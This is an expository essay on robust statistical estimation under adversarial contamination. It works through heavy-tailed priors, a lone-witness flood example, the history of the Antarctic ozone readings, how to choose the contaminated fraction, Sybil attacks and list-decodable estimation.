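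Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, trace the problem to the assumption that talent follows a bell curve. Under that prior, the agent moves every player's estimate toward the average by a fixed proportion, however unusual the player's record is. Assuming a wider spread of talent would reduce the adjustment for ordinary players as much as for exceptional ones. They instead use a Cauchy prior, whose heavy tails allow for a few players far better or worse than the rest. The agent then adjusts players near the average about as much as before and extreme ones less.

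| Player | First 45 attempts | Bell-curve prior | Cauchy prior | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .314 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .301 | .298 |
| Howard | .356 | .282 | .291 | .276 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .282 | .222 |
| Munson | .178 | .245 | .238 | .316 |

(The bell-curve figure for Clemente is .290 instead of .294 because Pericchi and Perez transform the averages before adjusting them.)

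The Cauchy prior cuts the error for Clemente from 0.056 to 0.032 and improves the prediction for Robinson. It worsens the predictions for Howard, Johnstone and Munson, whose early records were partly luck. Across all 18 players, the mean squared error falls by about 5%, from 0.001196 to 0.001137.

A more elaborate version had the lowest error, 0.001108, but predicted .291 for Clemente, almost exactly what the bell curve gave, so its lower error did not come from predicting him better. Its 80% prediction interval included his actual average, as did the intervals from two other Cauchy models, while the bell-curve intervals missed it. Eighteen players in one season are too few to establish a 5% improvement, and two standard measures of predictive fit slightly favoured the bell-curve models.

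The stakes are higher in medicine than in baseball. Efron (2010) remarked in his *Rejoinder* that nobody cares much about 40-year-old batting averages, but that pulling the estimate for "the Clemente of drugs" down from .400 to .294 would be less desirable. He still thought that researchers could not rely on direct evidence alone in large studies.

In an example from *A Case for Robust Bayesian Priors with Applications to Clinical Trials* (Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi, 2009), earlier compounds suggest that a drug helps about 20% of patients, and probably no more than 40%. A trial then finds that it helps 16 out of 20. With the conventional prior, the estimated response rate is 19/35, or 54%, which neither the earlier compounds nor the trial supports. With a Cauchy prior of the same centre and spread, the most probable rate is about 77%, close to the trial's 80%.

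A referee objected that a researcher who had carefully built a prior would want it to count, or would at least want to investigate the conflict. Fúquene and colleagues replied that people can describe the middle of their beliefs but rarely the tails, so the analyst should choose the tails for robustness. They also saw no harm in repeating an analysis with several priors.

The remedy suits batting averages and drug trials because the person making the estimate can count the hits and recoveries. An agent that can't verify the figures has to choose between underrating extreme claims that are true, such as Clemente's batting average, and believing ones that are false.

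### The lone witness

Sometimes only one source has the relevant evidence. Suppose that nine sources again estimate how many lives a flood threatens. Eight look at the river and give the same answers as before, between 3 and 6. The ninth has inspected the dam upstream, found it cracking, and correctly reports 40,000.

The truncated mean is 4.4 and the median is 4, the same as when the ninth source claimed a billion. Even the plain mean, at about 4,400, is only about a ninth of the true value.

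The mistake is to treat the nine answers as measurements of the same thing. The other eight sources had not seen the dam, so they would have reported the same figures whether or not it was cracking. Their reports have a likelihood ratio of 1 for the state of the dam and therefore should count neither for nor against the witness.

An agent that works with likelihood ratios can use her report while limiting its weight. Suppose the prior probability of a failing dam is one in a thousand and her warning is as reliable as the alarm in the running example. With ε at 1%, the warning multiplies the odds by at most 88, raising the probability to about 8%. The expected number of lives at stake is then over 3,000, enough to justify an evacuation or at least a second inspection. A liar in her position would have the same effect, so an agent that listens to her must accept some false evacuations.

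The agent also has to know beforehand who can see the dam. If any one of the nine could be the person with access, and the agent has no idea which, a warning from one of them is only about ten times more probable when the dam is failing than when it is sound, and it raises the probability of failure to just 1%. Knowing what each source can observe therefore makes the warning nine times stronger as evidence here, and no rule based only on the reported numbers can use that knowledge.

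### The Antarctic ozone readings

In the best-known case of analysts setting aside true extreme readings, the readings showed ozone loss over Antarctica. In May 1985, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a large fall in ozone above their Halley Bay station. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978, but NASA had not announced such a fall.

The popular explanation is that a computer discarded the evidence. *OZ6. The Loss of '84 and the Surprise of '85*, a teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, tells students that researchers instructed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range. Statisticians told a version in which NASA's robust methods suppressed the low readings. In *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, Pukelsheim (1990) tried to find the source of that story. A German newspaper had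 printed it, but the journalist had thrown away her notes. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen knew the story but not the facts behind it, and suggested asking NASA.

Richard McPeters, who headed NASA's ozone processing team, replied that the software never threw data out. It flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead, as possibly wrong. No one had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, explain that the limit came from the measurement method. The software estimated ozone by comparing the satellite's signal with 21 standard profiles, ranging from 200 to 650 units, and could not reliably process anything far outside that range.

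Because of a backlog, the team did not process the data for October 1983 until mid-1984, when it noticed a jump in the number of flagged readings over Antarctica. The scientists ruled out a satellite malfunction and looked for a ground measurement to compare. The only one available, from the South Pole station, was about 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180. The station's reading was wrong because the operators had used the wrong wavelengths, and the station's scientists withdrew it in 1986.

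New South Pole readings in October 1984 agreed with the satellite. In December, the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference held in Prague the following August. Farman's paper appeared between the submission and the conference.

Most of this account comes from members of the team, who had a reputation to defend, and McPeters admitted that the myth was hard to correct without appearing defensive. But the submission date and the withdrawn readings support their account. Gavin Schmidt, who had often repeated the popular story himself, concluded in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017) that it was mostly true but left out the team's own discovery.

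Farman gave a more critical account in an interview quoted in a reader's comment below Schmidt's article. He said that the software was flagging about 70% of the October data and that nobody was looking. But he also said that NASA knew about the low values by about January 1985, before his paper came out. His complaint may be fair for the months before mid-1984, when the data were still unprocessed.

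The satellite team did much of what Huber recommended. It didn't trust the extreme readings at once, but it kept and investigated them. The team took about four months to confirm the readings after noticing them, and much of that delay came from a false report of 300 that looked ordinary. A rule that suspects only extreme values would have accepted that report and rejected the correct readings.

Poor communication did as much harm as the flags. Farman's co-author Jonathan Shanklin wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm low readings at Halley Bay, but his letter went to a centre that did not handle the satellite data. Halley Bay did not send its measurements to the international archive, so the satellite team could not compare them. Japanese scientists also saw unusually low ozone at their Syowa station, and reported it at a conference where few people noticed.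 Three groups had evidence of the same extreme event, and each treated its evidence as a lone report. Schmidt thinks one of the other groups would soon have found the hole if Farman had not, and that this would have had a similar effect on the negotiations that led to the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals.

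## How should the assumed fraction be set, and what if the adversary can change it?

Huber's model takes ε as given, but an agent with a real channel has to choose it, and the choice determines how much a single report can influence the agent. The table uses the alarm case again, where responding uses 1 unit.

| Assumed ε | Cap on one alarm | Probability after one alarm | Alarms needed to pass even odds | Smallest stake that justifies responding to one alarm |
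|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | 0.9% | 2 | 112 |
| 0.1% | 817 | 0.08% | 3 | 1,220 |
| 1% | 88 | 0.009% | 4 | 11,300 |
| 10% | 8 | 0.0008% | 7 | 124,000 |

If ε is wrong by a factor of ten, the strength of one alarm will be wrong by a factor of roughly ten, and the combined strength of two alarms by a factor of roughly a hundred.

### Too low and too high

Suppose the agent assumes that the adversary controls 0.1% of the reports, but the worst-case adversary controls 10%. After two alarms the agent puts the probability of catastrophe at 40%, when the correct figure is about 0.007%. At a stake of 10,000 it responds to every alarm, about 100,000 times in a million reports, and loses about 92,000 units overall.

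If the agent assumes 10% but the adversary controls only 0.1%, the agent ignores every alarm at the same stake. Responding would have gained it about 7,900 units over a million reports, even against the worst adversary.

At a stake of 100,000, an agent that assumes too little contamination loses about 19,000 units, while one that assumes too much gives up about 89,000. So rounding ε up isn't necessarily the safer choice.

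For a single report, an agent that is unsure of ε needs only the average value of ε. Suppose it thinks ε is normally 0.1%, but that there is a one in 20 chance that someone has broken into the channel and writes 20% of the reports. The chance that an adversary chose the report is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.1%, and the cap is 81 instead of 817. The possible break-in accounts for more than 90% of that average, so the agent should think hardest about how likely a break-in is. With several reports, the average is not enough, because a break-in would affect all of them.

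### Can the reports reveal ε?

Rubio and Víšek remarked that statisticians had given little attention to estimating the contamination level, although knowing the level would often let an agent use a simpler and more efficient method.

Reports can give a lower bound on ε. If honest sources raise false alarms 0.01% of the time, but 1% of a long record consists of false alarms, an adversary must have sent at least about 1% of the reports. The record can't give an upper bound, because an adversary may also have sent any number of reports that look honest. Luo and Gao (2024) conclude in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* that no method can estimate ε from the data when the contamination can follow any distribution.

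An agent that only wants a good estimate hardly needs to know ε. It can compute the median without it. For methods that do require a value, the agent can use *Lepski's method*. The agent runs the estimator at each value on a grid of possible ε and puts an interval around each estimate, extending on either side by the error bound at that ε. The intervals for values at or above the true ε should all contain the truth, and so overlap. The agent uses the estimate for the smallest ε whose interval overlaps all the intervals for larger values. Its error is then at most three times the bound at the true ε. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) gives the same factor of 3 for not knowing ε. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) converts any robust method that needs a tight upper bound on ε into one that needs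 none and is about as accurate.

*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) corrupted 20% of the data and ran each method with assumed fractions from 1% to 46%. Most methods did about equally well across that range, but one got worse when the assumed fraction was too low. These results depend on the kind of corruption tested, because corrupting 20% of the reports can make a mean that drops only 1% of them arbitrarily wrong.

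### Knowing how wrong the estimate might be

Not knowing ε hurts the agent far more when it wants an interval that contains the truth 95% of the time. Luo and Gao show why with a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of its centre. Clean Laplace reports centred on 0 have exactly the same distribution as a mixture of 95% Laplace reports centred on 0.05 and 5% reports from a suitable adversary. The adversary's share is what remains after subtracting 95% of the shifted density from the original one. This remainder is never negative, so an adversary could produce it.

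An agent that can't rule out 5% contamination must include both 0 and 0.05 in its interval, even if it has unlimited reports and all of them are honest. The same construction works for distributions with heavier tails, which include most realistic distributions of stakes.

With a bell curve the remainder does become negative far from the centre, because a shifted centre would produce more extreme reports than actually arrive. The agent can use the missing reports to rule out the shifted centre, but they are rare, so it needs a great many reports to notice that they are missing. If n is the number of reports, the shortest possible interval shrinks in proportion to

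1/√n + ε when the agent knows ε, and

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)) when it knows only that ε is at most 5%.

If every report is honest, an agent that knows this can halve the width of its interval by collecting four times as many reports, for example 400 instead of 100. Without that knowledge, it has to raise the number of reports to the fourth power, from 100 to 100 million.

Luo and Gao give a formula that achieves this rate, but its constants are large. On 10,000 clean reports, it produces an interval about 1.2 standard deviations long, compared with about 0.2 for an agent that assumes 5% contamination and allows for the median's worst-case bias at that level. The formula becomes the better choice only with more reports than anyone could collect, so in practice an agent should assume a cautious upper limit on the contaminated fraction.

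Not knowing ε remains a problem with weaker adversaries and more complicated data. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) studies an adversary who can shift the values behind some reports but can't see or change the measurement noise. Not knowing ε still lengthens the interval. If the agent doesn't know the size of the noise either, the shortest possible length falls no faster than n^(−1/8), and halving that limit takes 256 times as many reports. For reports that each consist of many numbers, *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) finds that not knowing ε barely worsens an estimate but makes the region of uncertainty much larger. The paper also gives evidence that no fast algorithm can compute the best region.

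Rare events are a partial exception. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) shows that an agent can still adapt to an unknown ε with yes-or-no reports if the true probability is close to 0 or 1. Forged alarms add to the total number of alarms, so a low total limits how many could have been forged. If 10,000 past reports include no alarm, the agent can be 95% confident that alarms, real or forged, make up less than 0.03% of reports. If the adversary has been forging alarms at or below that rate and continues in the same way, a new alarm would multiply the odds by about 3,000 instead of 88. But an adversary may have avoided forging alarms in those 10,000 reports so that the agent would believe the next one.

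### The fraction among the largest claims

An agent may know ε for the whole channel and still be badly wrong about the largest claims. Suppose a million reports arrive, each about a different danger, and an adversary writes 10,000 of them, or 1%. Among the honest reports, one in a hundred claims a danger to at least 100 lives, one in 10,000 claims a danger to at least 10,000, and one in a million claims a danger to at least a million. Most of the adversary's reports are accurate and about small dangers.

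| Lives claimed | Honest reports | Adversary's reports | Adversary's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 980,100 | 9,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 to 10,000 | 9,801 | 700 | 7% |
| 10,000 to 1 million | 98 | 200 | 67% |
| Over 1 million | 1 | 100 | 99% |

An agent that took the overall 1% as the chance that any given report was a lie would be almost certain of a claim that is almost certainly false. The share it needs is the one among reports of that size:

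ε(N) = εh(N) / [(1 − ε)p(N) + εh(N)]

Here p(N) is the share of honest reports that claim a stake of about N, and h(N) is the share of the adversary's reports that do. As N grows, p(N) shrinks because real dangers of that size are rare. But h(N) need not shrink, so ε(N) can approach 1 even when ε is tiny.

Huber's cap already allows for this. At ε = 1%, the ceiling of 99 gives a claim of over a million lives a probability of about one in 10,000, as if all 10,000 of the adversary's reports made such claims. An agent that somehow knew only 100 of them (0.01% of all reports) did could use a ceiling of 9,999. Its probability would then be about 1%, matching the last row of the table.

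The cap does not give this protection if the agent selects reports before combining them. Suppose an office's staff pass on only claims that more than a million lives are at stake, and the director takes the median of the claims she receives. If 99% of those claims come from the adversary, her ε is 99% and the adversary controls the median.

The fraction also depends on the agent's own policy. If the agent pays on large claims, it will attract more of them, and most of the new ones will be false. A model with a fixed ε leaves out this effect.

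### Why checking small claims is not enough

A natural estimate of ε, based on the claims that are easy to investigate, can miss lies among the largest claims. Suppose the office checks 10,000 reports of fewer than 100 lives and finds them all accurate. It can then be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of small reports are false. In the example above, that conclusion would be correct even though 99% of the largest claims are lies.

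A patient liar, who tells the truth on small claims in order to be believed on a large one, is as likely as an honest source to have a perfect record on small claims. The record therefore doesn't change the odds between the two, though it does rule out careless liars. If the agent lowers ε, the assumed fraction, for sources with good records, it gives patient liars a reason to build them.

*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) gives an example that shows how many checks an agent may need to find a rare exception. In its simplest form, reviewers' answers about n claims establish that at most one is false. To find out whether one is false, and which, the agent has to verify a number of claims proportional to n. If there are 10,000 claims and the agent checks 100 at random, it has a 1% chance of finding the false one, if there is one.

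Managers of online work sometimes plant questions whose answers they already know, which Guo and Kong call "golden standard" tasks. This catches a liar only if the liar can't recognise the planted questions. The method is hard to use for claims that millions of lives depend on the agent, because the agent would need a claim of that kind that it knew to be true or false and that the source could not have checked.

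An agent learns much more from large claims if it can check them, even after the event. In the example, if it checks ten of the 101 largest claims, there is a 90% chance that all ten are false. The difficulty is greatest when the claim concerns something that has never happened, because there are no past cases to check.

### One sender with many names

An adversary can also raise ε by adding sources, as in a Sybil attack, where one participant in a network presents itself as many. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as all participants having about the same resources.

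Suppose a channel has 1,000 sources and ten are false, so ε is 1%. The false sources then have little effect on the median. If the same liars open a thousand more accounts, 1,010 of the 2,000 sources are false, even though the honest sources are as numerous and reliable as before. The false fraction is now 50.5%, which exceeds the breakdown point of the median and every other translation-invariant rule.

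The attack works even faster on an agent that multiplies likelihood ratios. If the agent in the alarm case applies the 1% to each account separately, one person with four accounts can make it nearly certain.

The number of accounts can also understate the number of people. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that several people often share one account, as when friends exchange passwords to share music they have bought. It found no solution to the attack that works everywhere.

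### What counts as one source?

The limit ε has to attach to something, and the protection depends on what:

- **An account.** An adversary can get past the limit by opening more accounts.
- **A person.** An authority that checks identity documents can stop one person from posing as a thousand. It can't stop an employer from telling a thousand real people what to report.
- **An institution.** This covers instructions from above, but not a forger who has broken into the network that several institutions use.
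- **A channel.** If all the messages pass through one server, whoever controls the server can write all of them.

The assumed fraction should be set for each part of the system that an adversary would have to capture separately. Suppose a thousand sources send alarms, and all of their messages pass through two independent networks, each with a 1% chance of capture. Each network can contribute a likelihood ratio of at most 99, so together they multiply the odds by at most 9,801. If the prior probability of catastrophe is one in a million, the alarms can raise it to only about 1%. Adding more sources to the same two networks would not raise that limit, but a third independent network with the same chance of capture would raise it to just under 50%.

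A unit that is too broad also wastes evidence. If twenty agencies are independent but the agent treats them as one source because they belong to the same government, the agent caps their combined likelihood ratio at 99. A few of them together could have overcome a prior of one in a million. The agent therefore needs to know who runs the servers and who gives the orders, information that the reports themselves don't contain.

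### When most reports may be false

If adversaries may be in the majority, no rule can extract one reliable answer from the reports alone. An agent can still give a short list of candidate answers or verify a few answers itself.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, proved guarantees for both. Let α be the share of honest reports. Suppose 20 of 100 sources honestly put the deaths from a flood at about 4, so α = 20%. The other 80 can form at most four groups that size, for example around 50, 500, 5,000 and a billion. The agent lists all five figures and knows that one of them is about right. In general the list needs about 1/α entries. If honest reports have a standard deviation of σ, the best entry is within roughly σ/√α of the true average, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is about 2.2σ in this example.

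The agent can then pick the right entry using a small number of reports it has verified as honest. Charikar and colleagues expect the number needed to grow with the logarithm of the list's length, so doubling the list would add a fixed number of reports to verify.

Greater accuracy takes a much longer list. For honest reports that follow a bell curve, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) proved in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* that the logarithm of the required length grows in proportion to log²(1/α) divided by the square of the permitted error. Halving the error raises the length to the fourth power, so 100 candidates become 100 million. They also proved that no method can do better, apart from constants. When the error halves, their method also uses about sixteen times as many verified reports to choose among the candidates.

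Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, apply the idea to ratings. A manager wants to select the best share β of a set of items, such as essays or product reviews. Many people each rate a few items on a scale from 0 to 1, and the manager rates a few too. A share α of the raters are reliable, meaning their ratings match the manager's on average and their errors are independent. The others may collude and know how the reliable raters behave.

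The algorithm looks for large groups of raters who agree with one another. Reliable raters form one such group, and there can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size, so the manager can use their own ratings to test each group. Without the manager's ratings, the task is impossible when α is below one half, because adversaries can copy the reliable raters' pattern with the items shuffled.

With 99% probability, the selected items are on average no more than a chosen amount δ worse than the true best ones. If β is the fraction of items to select and α the fraction of raters who are honest, the manager has to rate 1/(βδ²) items and each rater 1/(βα³δ⁴), ignoring constants and logarithms. To select the best tenth of the items with a δ of 0.1, the manager rates about 1,000, whether there are 100,000 items or 100 million. Each rater has to rate eight times as many items if α halves.

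Meister and Valiant show that the reliable share can be smaller still if there are enough reviewers. Each reviewer gives yes-or-no answers about r random items, and reliable ones are wrong with probability p. A fixed number of verified answers is enough to recover nearly all the true answers, as long as

α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r

If each reviewer answers ten items and reliable reviewers make no errors, one reliable reviewer in 1,023 is enough. If reliable reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, about one in 357 is needed. At or below the limit, the adversaries can make every pattern of answers equally common, which leaves no information in the data. The result requires more than n^r reviewers for n items with r answers each, so with ten answers each it is impractical even for 100 items.

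These guarantees apply to averages or to nearly all items, so the remaining errors may fall on the items that matter most. If Steinhardt and colleagues' manager selects 100 items with a δ of 0.1, ten of them could be worthless even if the 100 best items were all perfect. In Meister and Valiant's result, the agent may be wrong about a small share of the items, and an adversary could arrange for those to be the largest claims.

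A list of candidate answers gives the agent no new information about a single alarm, because it already knew that the catastrophe was either real or not. A verified answer would settle the question, but only if it is about that alarm.
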